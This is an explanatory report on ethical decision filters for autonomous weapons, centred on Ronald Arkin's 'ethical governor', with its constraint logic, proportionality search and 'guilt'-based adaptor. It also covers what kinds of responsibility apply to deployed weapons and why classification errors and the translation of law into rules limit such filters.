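# Ethical Decision Filters and Moral Accountability in Autonomous Weapons

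## What is a decision filter, and what does accountability require?

A decision filter is software that sits between a weapon's controller and its actuators and permits, alters or blocks a proposed attack according to stored rules. Engineers have proposed such filters for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Most of the rules would come from the laws of war and from a military force's orders to its members about when they may shoot. The best-known design is roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype meant to keep a machine's use of lethal force within those laws and orders.

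A filter of this kind is a safety device. Some of its supporters have hoped it would also help settle who answers when a weapon with no soldier at the trigger kills the wrong person. Whether it can help depends largely on what "answers" means, because the word has several senses.

### The weapon and the filter

The term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, which is the central complaint of Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise finds no agreed definition in international forums. The US Department of Defense does have a definition. Its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. This includes weapons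 that an operator supervises and can stop. It excludes weapons that attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has picked. An operator could pick a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank.

In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) uses "autonomous" more narrowly, only for weapons that are wholly "out of the loop" of human supervision. The wider American usage suits this report better because a supervisor with two seconds to press a stop button may make very little difference to who lives.

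None of this requires advanced AI. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, along with the V2U, a Russian drone in Ukraine that reportedly uses AI to find and destroy other targets by itself. A weapon that can act alone is not always used that way. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out an entire attack alone, but in practice an operator makes the final decision on each strike, according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive. Letting such a machine act alone is a human act like any other, because somebody has to choose to do it.

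The word "autonomous" should also not be taken to imply that a weapon can bear moral responsibility. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the strong autonomy that philosophers treat as the basis of responsibility and personhood from a weak technical kind, which is the degree to which a system runs without human control. A system can have the weak kind without the strong. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, takes a similar distinction from the scholar Heather Roff, between giving oneself one's own laws and merely having the ability and authorization to carry out a task. Autonomous weapons, like robot vacuum cleaners, are autonomous in the weak sense, and any claim that they are more than that needs a separate argument.

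A decision filter sits between a robot's controller and its actuators. The controller is the program that turns sensor data into commands, and the actuators are the parts that exert force on the world, such as a gripper or a wheel. Suppose an armed drone's camera picks up a truck. The controller classifies it as an enemy supply vehicle and issues a command to fire a missile at it. Without a filter, the command would go straight to the release mechanism. The filter is a separate program that receives the command first, along with the system's data on the target's type and location, what is nearby, and how large the blast will be. It compares the data with its rules, then allows the command, blocks it, or changes it, for example by choosing a smaller warhead or a later time to fire.

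A filter can therefore only restrain a weapon. It does not propose attacks, so it cannot compensate when the weapon overlooks a real threat. It also relies on the controller's description of the scene. If the controller has labeled a school bus a troop carrier, the filter will treat the bus as one, even if its rules are sound.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, it would be natural to treat the filter as part of the weapon, as brakes are part of a car, rather than as an outside check on it.

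### The rules a filter would apply

Distinction is the legal duty to attack only combatants and military objects. A gunner may fire on a tank but not on the family car behind it. (Philosophers often call this rule "discrimination", as Schieman does.)

Proportionality is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the expected military advantage. For example, an air force may not flatten an apartment block full of civilians to kill one sniper on the roof. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack can cause far more civilian harm than expected and still have been lawful. It does not mean matching the enemy's level of violence, and there is no agreed numerical threshold for excessive harm.

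Military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Troops who have taken a town may not burn its houses out of revenge.

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its members may or must use force. They can be stricter than the law and can change from one mission to the next. A general might forbid any shot within 300 meters of a hospital, even at an enemy tank that the law would allow the troops to attack. A program can measure that distance, but it is much less clear what it would measure to find that a harm is excessive.

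These rules bind people. Under the Department of Defense directive, those who authorize, direct or operate an autonomous weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. Miller argues that the duty should stay with people because it is unreasonable to expect anything but a human operator to grasp moral principles, among them the laws of war, and act on them. Installing a filter does not transfer this duty to the software, so a commander whose drone's filter blocks nine unlawful attacks but allows a tenth must still explain the tenth.

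### Four senses of "responsible"

Someone may have to explain a killing without being guilty of it, though, as a simpler case helps to show. A clerk in a hurry leaves the gate of a builder's yard unlatched, against clear instructions, and the guard dog gets out and bites a passing cyclist. Who is responsible?

The dog is causally responsible for the wound, because causal responsibility requires only having brought the harm about. Miller ascribes it to volcanoes as well as to people.

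The clerk deserves the blame. Someone is morally responsible for an act or its outcome if they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it. People don't think the dog deserves blame in this sense, even if its handler shouts at it.

Then there is the question of who must pay. In many places the law makes the owner of a dog pay for a bite even when the owner took every reasonable care. So the building company is legally liable, and it may have done nothing wrong. (Criminal liability sits closer to blame, since most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind.)

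Finally, the yard manager, who was at home at the time, must explain to the cyclist and the company's directors how a guard dog came to be loose on a public road. The manager is accountable, which means having to explain an act to others and bear the consequences they impose.

If the clerk had latched the gate properly, and the latch had snapped because of a flaw that nobody could have seen, the dog would still have caused the wound, the company would still have to pay and the manager would still have to explain, but nobody would be to blame. Most people would accept this as an accident. But when a weapon kills a family, many philosophers think that somebody ought to be to blame, and they call a case in which nobody can fairly be blamed a "responsibility gap".

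Miller sorts these senses slightly differently. He groups legal liability and organizational accountability under "institutional responsibility", which people have because of their roles. This fits the manager, who owes the explanation because of the job and not because of any action that evening. But liability is met without accountability often enough that the two need separate names. For example, a company can settle a lawsuit and pay the cyclist in full without ever explaining anything.

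A person can also be accountable for a decision without deserving much blame for it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Other men pulled the triggers, and it is hard to say what Ramos should have done differently on the evidence he had, so it is at least doubtful that he deserves much blame. He still owed his commander an account, and he gave it before anyone had investigated who was at fault.

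### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually set three conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had control over the act, known what they were doing, and been able to respond to moral reasons.

The clerk meets all three, but a small change to the story could remove any one of them. If a burglar had shoved the clerk into the gate and burst the latch, the clerk would have had no control. If nobody had ever mentioned a dog, the clerk would not have known what an open gate meant. A three-year-old who lifted the latch to watch the dog run would have control and, in a way, know what would happen, but could not yet weigh a stranger's injury against the fun of watching. Animals are in a similar position. Müller observes that simple animals can feel pain but cannot make justified choices, so harm to them matters even though they have no responsibilities.

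The knowledge condition needs a qualification, because ignorance excuses people only when it is reasonable. Miller argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon that learns, and so behaves unpredictably, are to blame for the resulting unjust harm if they knew or should have known that it was unpredictable. Schieman holds commanders to a standard at least as demanding. Because war is so grave, Schieman argues, a commander's competence is itself a moral matter, and good intentions do not make up for incompetence.

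The difficult condition for machines is the capacity to respond to moral reasons. A smoke alarm sounds when there is smoke, which is a reason to leave the building, but the alarm has no grasp of fire or of anybody's safety. It reacts to the smoke without treating it as a reason. Miller draws this distinction when he writes that human control involves responding to moral reasons as moral reasons. Schieman's term is "moral understanding", roughly the ability to pick out what matters morally in a situation and give it the right weight. A filter that stops a weapon from firing on ambulances contains a rule that coincides with a moral reason. Whether a more capable filter could respond to the reason itself bears directly on whether a weapon could be a moral agent, a being whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can praise or blame for them.

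Accountability does not require guilt, since the yard manager owes an explanation without having done anything wrong. But nobody demands an explanation from the dog, and accountability does seem to require a being that could be guilty, one that can understand such a demand and to which the consequences can matter. Companies look like a counterexample, because courts and regulators regularly hold them to account. Miller replies that human beings partly make up a company and their actions make up what it does, whereas no human beings make up a robot in this way.

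### Two claims about filters

"Filters bring accountability" can therefore mean two quite different things.

It can mean that a filter makes the weapon accountable. *Accountable Autonomous Agents*, a paper listed among the publications of Arkin's group, the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab, at least hints at this idea in its title. For the claim to be true, the weapon would have to explain its attacks to others and bear the consequences they impose. Explicit rules may help with something like the explaining, since the software can print out which rule it applied. Bearing consequences is much harder, and Miller denies that anyone can hold a robot accountable or punish it.

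It can also mean that a filter makes people more accountable for the weapon. Much of Arkin's work supports this meaning. Arkin and colleagues designed the ethical governor to warn the operator of a possible breach of the rules when it intervenes. A companion prototype, described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), advises operators of their responsibility before a mission begins. The technology writer Paul Hyman quotes Arkin on another feature, which sends a message to military lawyers for review after the action. Arkin hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. In each case, the software informs a person, and a person bears any consequences. The warnings also affect whether an operator can be blamed, since someone who has read one can hardly plead ignorance afterwards.

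The builder's yard example shows that safety and accountability are largely separate. A muzzle would make the dog safer but no more accountable. A camera on the gate wouldn't affect the dog, but the clerk could no longer deny having left the latch open. A filter might improve safety, accountability, or both, and evidence that it prevents unlawful attacks supports only the claim about safety.

The claim about people is the more modest of the two, but it could still be false. An operator who would once have double-checked the target may fire because the software gave no warning, and may later use that as an excuse. The filter would then make people less accountable. The outcome will depend less on the code than on who reads the warnings and what happens to those who ignore them.

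## How does the ethical governor decide whether a weapon may fire?

The ethical governor came out of a small research project that Arkin proposed to the US Army Research Office in 2006. In Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, he calls the project "a hard sell". When he brought up robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting, he was surprised that nobody laughed him out of the room. He received $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier defense grants, and he suggests that the amount may reflect the Defense Department's limited enthusiasm for the subject.

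Arkin's project began with a year surveying opinion about lethal robots, followed by a year on design and a year on a prototype. The final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), lists a staff of three half-time graduate students, a part-time undergraduate and Arkin himself, working a tenth of his time.

Arkin hypothesized that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and his team designed four pieces of software toward that goal. The ethical governor checks each attack just before it is carried out. Ethical behavioral control would shape the robot's behaviors so that they never propose an unlawful attack. The ethical adaptor restricts the robot's weapons after an attack goes wrong, and the responsibility advisor informs operators of the responsibility they are accepting.

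The governor is named after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, lecture slides on Arkin's book about the project, extends the comparison to behavioral control: "Don't shovel too much coal to begin with!" But behavioral control remained a sketch. Arkin called his design for it "initial thoughts", and in the 2009 demonstrations the governor had to restrain a controller that proposed attacking every enemy it identified.

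### The formal aim

Arkin's team states the governor's job in terms of sets. Take all the responses that a robot could make to a situation, from turning left to dropping a bomb. Some of these are lethal, and some of the lethal ones break at least one stored constraint. Call this last group U, for "unethical". The aim is that no response ρ (the Greek letter rho) that reaches the actuators belongs to U:

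ρ ∉ U

When the controller proposes a lethal response, the governor either confirms that it lies outside U or replaces it with the null response, ∅ (not firing). The robot then continues its mission. In Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, the governor can also replace the proposed attack with an acceptable alternative.

In this formalism, a response is "ethical" if it satisfies the constraints. Arkin's definition, which Briggs quotes, requires the constraints to "span" the laws of war and the rules of engagement over every situation that the robot can discern. That is hard to achieve with a list that people write by hand. If they forget to include dams, then bombing a dam falls outside U and counts as ethical by definition. The guarantee therefore depends on the list being complete and correct.

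### From sensor data to evidence

The constraints are logical formulas, so the governor must first turn sensor data, such as camera images, into statements that are either true or false.

The robot's perceptual system describes each object as a pair, (p, λ), where p is a class, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and λ (lambda) measures how certain the classification is. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold τ (tau) for each class. If λ is below τ, the response is null. Suppose τ for enemy tanks is 0.9 and the system classifies a shape under some trees as a tank with a certainty of 0.85. The robot is not permitted to fire, but it could fly closer to get a better view. Arkin and colleagues recommend this kind of tactic over firing before the target has been identified.

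The formalism does not fix the value of τ. If the commander had chosen 0.8, the same shape would have been a target, on the same evidence and under the same laws of war. The scheme also needs λ to be reliable. Arkin and colleagues assume that accurate target recognition is achievable, but concede that it was then beyond the state of the art in most situations.

A module called the evidence generator combines this information with the proposed attack, a map of the mission area and any outside intelligence. It produces assertions such as "the target is within a kill zone" (an area where the mission's orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts these assertions on an "evidence blackboard", a shared memory that the rest of the governor reads. The generator recomputes the evidence every time the controller proposes a response, so a truck that has driven away from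 a hospital is no longer listed as near it.

By this point, the blackboard records that the robot has identified its target but not how certain the identification is. The formulas therefore treat a tank that barely cleared the threshold the same as one that cleared it easily.

### What a constraint contains

Each constraint is a record with seven fields. The example below is one that Arkin's team used in the prototype.

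| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A short label | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The law or order in ordinary language | Bans attacks on cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science |
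| Classification | The principle behind the rule, such as proportionality, used to sort rules | (not shown) |
| Logical form | The formula that the software evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

("Discriminated" means identified with enough certainty, and "Prox" is short for proximity.)

The governor uses the two descriptions and the origin only to show an operator why it blocked an attack. Changing them would not change which targets the robot fires on.

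The logical form is what matters, and in this example it does not match the description. The description bans attacks on cultural property, but the formula bans attacks on any identified target *near* a cultural landmark, even if the attack would leave the landmark untouched. The formula also doesn't define "near", so another part of the software has to. This mismatch errs on the side of caution, but an operator who read only the description would be just as unable to see a mismatch that allowed attacks the description bans.

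The formulas use propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". The design diagrams mention deontic logic, a richer kind with operators for what is obligatory or permitted, but the prototype doesn't use it. Its "obligations" and "prohibitions" are labels that sort the formulas into two lists. Arkin and colleagues think a simple logic is enough for war because the laws of war and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they forbid and require, but they would expect to need deontic logic for health care. Arkin also told Robohub, a robotics website, that the logic "doesn't have to be deep".

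The governor stores its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds those that persist across missions, chiefly the laws of war. Changing them requires "two-key permission", so that one person cannot do it alone. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which can forbid attacks or require them. Long-term memory contains only prohibitions, so any obligation to fire comes from orders someone gave for that mission.

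An operator can get around the two keys by switching off a constraint instead of rewriting it. Operator overrides also use the "active" field, and the governor ignores any inactive constraint. The responsibility advisor is supposed to control these overrides.

### The order of the tests

The governor considers an attack only if the robot has authorization to use lethal force, the target has some military importance, and a person has accepted responsibility for the mission. It then applies four tests in order:

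1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty.
2. Every active prohibition must be false.
3. At least one active obligation to fire must be true.
4. There must be a proportionate way to carry out the attack.

If D stands for the identification, F₁, F₂ and so on for the prohibitions, and O₁, O₂ and so on for the obligations, the first three tests amount to a single formula:

D AND NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR …) AND (O₁ OR O₂ OR …)

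A single true prohibition blocks the attack, however many obligations favor it. The weapon could never fire with no obligations in memory, but with no prohibitions it could fire on anything its orders told it to attack, subject only to the proportionality test. A planner who leaves out a prohibition may therefore cause a massacre, whereas leaving out an obligation makes the drone return without dropping its bombs.

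The third test is unusual because it requires that the mission's orders oblige the robot to carry out any lethal act. Rules of engagement often say when soldiers *may* fire and leave the decision to them. In their work on the responsibility advisor, Arkin and colleagues argue that permission is not enough for a robot. If every attack has to match an explicit order that an operator read and accepted before takeoff, it is easier to establish who authorized the attack.

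"Obligation" is a slightly misleading word. The governor only checks attacks that the controller proposes, so an obligation cannot make a passive robot shoot. In practice, the obligations work as a list of approved targets. The governor lacks a soldier's discretion. A soldier with permission to fire on a convoy may see that the drivers are teenagers and decide not to fire. The governor would allow the same attack if it passed all four tests, unless someone had already written a rule about teenage drivers.

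When enemies have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, the algorithm reclassifies them as noncombatants and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner. But it does this only after a prohibition has blocked the attack. A surrendering soldier's protection therefore depends on a prohibition that covers surrender and a perceptual system that can detect when someone is surrendering.

### Calculating proportionality

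The fourth test works differently from the others, because it estimates damage as well as checking rules. A component called the collateral damage estimator looks for a weapon and a release position that will destroy the target without causing too much harm to civilians and their property. For this it needs figures on each weapon. The prototype used invented ones, including these for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

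| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

A blast does not spread twice as far for civilians as for soldiers, so the larger civilian radius is presumably a safety margin.

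The software uses such figures and a map of the surroundings to estimate the structural damage and the casualties, and combines them into a score that Arkin's team calls "carnage". A second table lists how much collateral damage is acceptable for each level of military necessity, which here means the target's priority on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage that the governor tolerates |
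|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High (the top category) |

These values are hypothetical and should not be read as anyone's view of what a civilian life is worth. Levels 3 and 4 are identical, but level 5 sets no limit on collateral damage, so only the prohibitions protect civilians there. A governor of this design needs a similar table with real values. Whoever filled it in would be deciding what counts as "excessive" harm for every attack on the mission before seeing any of them.

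To find an acceptable attack, the estimator starts with the weapon that is most effective against the target. From the release positions where that weapon would destroy the target, it discards any that violate a prohibition and keeps the one that would cause the least carnage. If the table permits that much carnage, the search ends and the robot may fire. Otherwise, the estimator repeats the process with a less effective weapon. If no weapon qualifies, the governor blocks the attack.

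The software minimizes harm across the positions for one weapon, but not across weapons. If the best position for a bomb would kill two bystanders and the table allows this, the search stops at the bomb and never evaluates a missile that would kill none.

The program stops at the first acceptable weapon, which conflicts with the principle its design is supposed to follow, the philosopher Michael Walzer's "double intention". The traditional doctrine of double effect allows an attacker to cause civilian deaths that are foreseen but not intended, as long as they are not disproportionate. Walzer thought this too lax. His principle also requires attackers to try to reduce civilian casualties, and Arkin and colleagues describe this duty as reducing them "as far as possible".

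The algorithm starts with the strongest weapon without comparing it with weaker ones. On the prototype's figures, a Hellfire has only a one-in-five chance of destroying a small convoy, and a convoy that survives may go on to kill people. Even four Hellfires, if each has an independent chance, would succeed only about 59% of the time, against 90% for a single bomb. A commander who compared the two weapons might therefore reasonably choose the bomb.

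### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. In the two scenarios described here, a simulated drone flies a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. Its orders allow it to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The targets have a military necessity of 2, which permits only low collateral damage.

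In the first scenario, which Arkin and colleagues say they based loosely on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller commands an attack, and the evidence generator posts assertions, including that the drone has identified the target, that the target is a group of soldiers, and that it is within the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. Because the software counts a cemetery as a landmark, the cultural property prohibition becomes true and the second test fails. The governor suppresses the attack and reports which constraint was responsible, and the drone resumes its mission.

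Most people would probably agree with the outcome, but the rule that blocked the attack concerns cemeteries, not funerals. If the soldiers had been burying their dead in an open field, the rule would not have applied and the governor would have gone on to the next test.

In the second scenario, the drone identifies an enemy convoy in the other kill zone, with a hospital nearby to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies, but one obligation does, which is to attack enemy convoys. The governor therefore goes on to calculate proportionality, starting with the GBU-12.

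Some release positions would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. Others would damage the apartment building, which would exceed the limit on collateral damage. Eventually the search finds a position from which the bomb would destroy the convoy and damage neither building. The people in the taxi might die, but the table permits low collateral damage at this level, so the governor allows the attack.

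Anyone in the taxi might have been safer if the algorithm had kept searching. The drone was also carrying Hellfires, which in the prototype's figures harm civilians only within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. A Hellfire would probably have spared the taxi unless the taxi was almost touching the convoy. With a 20% success rate, it would probably also have failed against the convoy, but many people would accept that risk to save a taxi driver when the target is low-priority. The algorithm never compared the two weapons because it stopped searching before it reached the Hellfire.

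The scenarios also treat the cemetery and the hospital differently. The soldiers near the cemetery could not be attacked at all, whereas the convoy near the hospital could be attacked as long as the bomb did not damage the building. It is hard to think of a good reason to protect a cemetery more strictly than a hospital. More likely, someone wrote one formula about proximity to the target and another about blast damage without comparing them. Two scenarios were enough to reveal this inconsistency, and a full set of constraints would create many more opportunities for similar ones.

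The demonstration showed that the logic runs. Given a set of assertions and constraints, the software blocked one attack, found a release position for another that satisfied its rules, and could report the reasons for both results. This was worth showing in 2009, when it was an open question whether anyone could build such a system.

But in both scenarios the robot has already identified the enemy correctly before the governor starts. The drone never mistakes farmers for soldiers, and no hospitals are missing from the map. The demonstration involved no real aircraft and no enemy trying to deceive the robot. It also did not compare the governor with soldiers facing the same choices, so it provides no evidence for Arkin's hypothesis that robots could do better. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin called the work "very preliminary", said it was too early to tell whether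 it would succeed, and listed target recognition and the translation of the law into usable code among the "daunting problems" that remained.

### The ethical adaptor

The governor relies on forecasts of damage, and these can be wrong. The ethical adaptor is meant to limit the consequences by taking weapons away from a robot whose attacks do more harm than predicted. It does this with a variable that Arkin's team calls "guilt". (Whether this has anything to do with real guilt is a separate question. Arkin and colleagues say that the robot feels nothing.)

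Guilt can rise for two reasons. An operator or other friendly personnel may criticize the robot's performance, or the robot's own assessment after an attack may reveal a problem. For the assessment, the software estimates the actual damage from its sensors, reports from troops on the ground and other intelligence. It then compares the result with the forecast that the governor made before firing. If the difference is greater than a set tolerance, the adaptor adds guilt according to this formula:

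Guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β (beta) measures how bad the event was, θ (theta) is a threshold set for the robot at the start of the mission, and *a* is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. The formula comes from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck that predicts how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. Arkin's team uses it to calculate an amount of guilt instead of a probability.

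To get β, the adaptor multiplies four quantities by weights and adds them up, along with any adjustment from the operator. The test scenario used these weights:

| Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allowed, by size of misestimate | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's military necessity allowed, by size of misestimate | 25 |

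In that scenario, an unmanned helicopter patrols two kill zones with bombs, Hellfires and a chain gun. The maximum level of guilt is 100. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75. The helicopter bombs an enemy unit after forecasting no civilian casualties and no excessive structural damage. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter's sensors detect a badly damaged building nearby. The adaptor counts both forecasts as too low by one level. With no friendly casualties, and with θ and the operator's adjustment left out, the calculation is:

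0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. The total of 57.75 is above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disables them for the rest of the mission. The helicopter attacks its next target with a Hellfire, and the attack again hurts more civilians than the software forecast. Guilt reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables every weapon. In the notation used earlier, U now includes all lethal responses, and the governor must replace any of them with ∅. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance. It gets its weapons back only after a review of the mission or if an operator overrides the adaptor.

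Arkin and colleagues stress that the weights are arbitrary and offer the adaptor only as a proof of concept. But some of its oddities come from the structure of the formula and would remain with better weights. The variable mostly measures forecast errors. These contributed 56.25 of the 57.75 points, while the two deaths contributed just 1.5. If the forecasts had been right, the self-assessment would have added nothing, however many civilians had died. For example, the governor had already counted the possible deaths of the people in the taxi, so killing them would not have counted as a forecast error.

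Military importance is also counted twice. The two heaviest weights for harm to civilians and their property apply only to harm beyond what the target's importance already excuses. The total is then multiplied by the scaling factor, which falls from 1 for a low-priority mission to 0.5 for a high-priority one. A robot on an important mission can therefore make worse mistakes before it loses its weapons.

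Arkin and colleagues reply to doubts about the parameters by pointing out that the adaptor can only make the robot less destructive as guilt builds up, and that this is better than having no such mechanism. That seems right, since a robot that has just misjudged a bomb blast should probably not drop another bomb. But the adaptor does not correct the faulty forecasts. In the scenario, the second forecast was also wrong, and more civilians were hurt before the shooting stopped. The design includes a review after each mission that could turn such mistakes into new prohibitions, but the team had not implemented it.

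The Army project ended in 2009. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers on such projects hand in their work and get "little or no feedback", and he did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use the governor. He told Robohub that his group had also developed an "intervening" ethical governor for health care. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he hoped to give robots that look after children or the elderly compassion and remorse as well as guilt.

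## Can a filter apply the laws of war correctly?

The ethical governor checks facts against rules, so it can go wrong if either is wrong. Arkin's team openly assumed that the facts would be right. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, quote the team's statement that it was "a major assumption" that a robot could tell targets apart accurately and measure its own uncertainty "despite the fog of war".

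### Telling combatants from civilians

Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone is watching a town of 1,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants. Its software flags 90% of the combatants, and it also flags 5% of the civilians by mistake. That sounds like a good classifier. But it flags 90 combatants and 45 civilians, so 45 of the 135 people on its target list are civilians, or one in three. As a formula, the chance that a flagged person really is a combatant is:

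(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67

The result depends heavily on how many combatants there are to find. Here is the same software in three different towns:

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

This is a problem for λ, the governor's measure of certainty. If engineers calibrated λ on footage in which half the people were combatants, it would be about 0.95 for anyone the software flagged, which is above a threshold of 0.9. In the town with 100 combatants, the true figure is 0.67, so the drone should hold its fire, but λ would still be 0.95. Correcting it would require knowing roughly what share of the townspeople are combatants, which is often what armies send drones to find out.

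A better classifier would help, but for 95% of the people on the list to be combatants, it could flag only about 0.5% of the civilians, a tenth of the original rate.

The rest of the filter offers little protection against these mistakes. If the software wrongly flags a baker as a target, the filter might stop the attack only if a mosque or hospital is nearby. Spiegel (2024) argues in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that a robot must classify a situation correctly before it can apply any coded rule, and that this is very hard even for people when fighters wear no uniforms. Spiegel also notes that machines already classify better than most experts in parts of medicine, such as radiology. That is a fair reason not to rule out progress, but fighters may disguise themselves as civilians to avoid attack, a problem radiology does not have.

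In *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Noto La Diega (2018) gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children near a soldier, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns. A machine might classify this as one person running toward two armed people. Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that armies could use them where such scenes are unlikely, such as against a tank formation in a remote desert. Noto La Diega answers that wounded soldiers, whom the law protects, may be lost in that desert too. That is possible, but the table suggests that the supporters have the stronger argument, because where almost everyone is a combatant, even a mediocre classifier makes few fatal mistakes about civilians. However, a weapon's accuracy in the desert reveals very little about how it would perform in a town.

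### Turning law into rules

Even if the drone identified everyone correctly, it would still have to apply the law. Schieman (2024) argues in *LAWS and the Law* that this is much harder than it looks, because people do it without noticing how. Schieman describes three obstacles.

One difficulty is the variety of rules. A machine could follow "If the dishwasher is empty, rinse your dish and place it into the dishwasher" because it specifies a condition and an action. "Treat people with respect" applies to many situations without specifying either. Rules also differ in whether they forbid, require or merely permit. The laws of war include all these kinds of rules, and most are more abstract than a computer command. The governor's two lists, of prohibitions and obligations, can represent a 300-meter limit around a hospital better than a duty of care.

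Another obstacle is that the meanings of words shift. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces to take "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air to avoid civilian losses. Depending on how strictly "reasonable" is read, this could forbid a great deal or almost nothing. People interpret the word using the norms of their community, which vary. Schieman has the same problem at home when setting rules for a child. "Don't hit people" is too simple, because the child may need to fend off an attacker, but adding "unless it is strictly necessary" brings back the vagueness the rule was meant to remove.

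The last is what Schieman calls global reasoning, the need to read each rule in light of the others and of past cases. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual interprets this as a ban on assassination and on offering rewards for an enemy "dead or alive", which nobody could work out from the sentence alone. Schieman's example from recent wars is more troubling. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counterinsurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles, even some that seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. A filter with both rules would find no emblem and allow the attack, even though the reason for protecting medical vehicles, that wounded people need care, also applies to the unmarked one.

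Arkin told Robohub that his team never tried to capture all the laws of war. It would encode only those relevant to a narrow task, such as countering snipers or clearing a building, in a war between states rather than a counterinsurgency. A human would judge the target's military necessity. Before the mission, lawyers and engineers could debate in an office what "reasonable" means, so the weapon would not have to interpret anything.

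This seems to me the right reply to the problem of legal vocabulary, and it concedes a lot.

Few recent wars have been clear-cut conflicts between states. Limiting a filter to narrow missions also simplifies the rules more than the facts. Clearing a building involves only a short list of laws, but a family may be hiding in the kitchen. Someone still has to notice when a mission is no longer narrow.

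Another reply is to drop explicit rules and train the weapon on thousands of lawful decisions. If it then behaved lawfully, perhaps it would not matter whether it was following rules. Schieman has some sympathy for this view but doubts that the weapon would learn the right rule. It might learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, but with the unstated condition that other things are equal, and nobody could inspect it to find out. Schieman also argues that trained systems cope badly with unfamiliar cases, though this objection has weakened since the first months of ChatGPT, more than the one about inspection has. Arkin's team had a related worry and kept machine learning out of the field because it feared that a robot would start to generalize about targets.

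### A limit from computability theory

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue mathematically in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that no machine can always act morally. They describe a case in which one of two choices is clearly right and all the information is available, but no algorithm can reliably find the right one.

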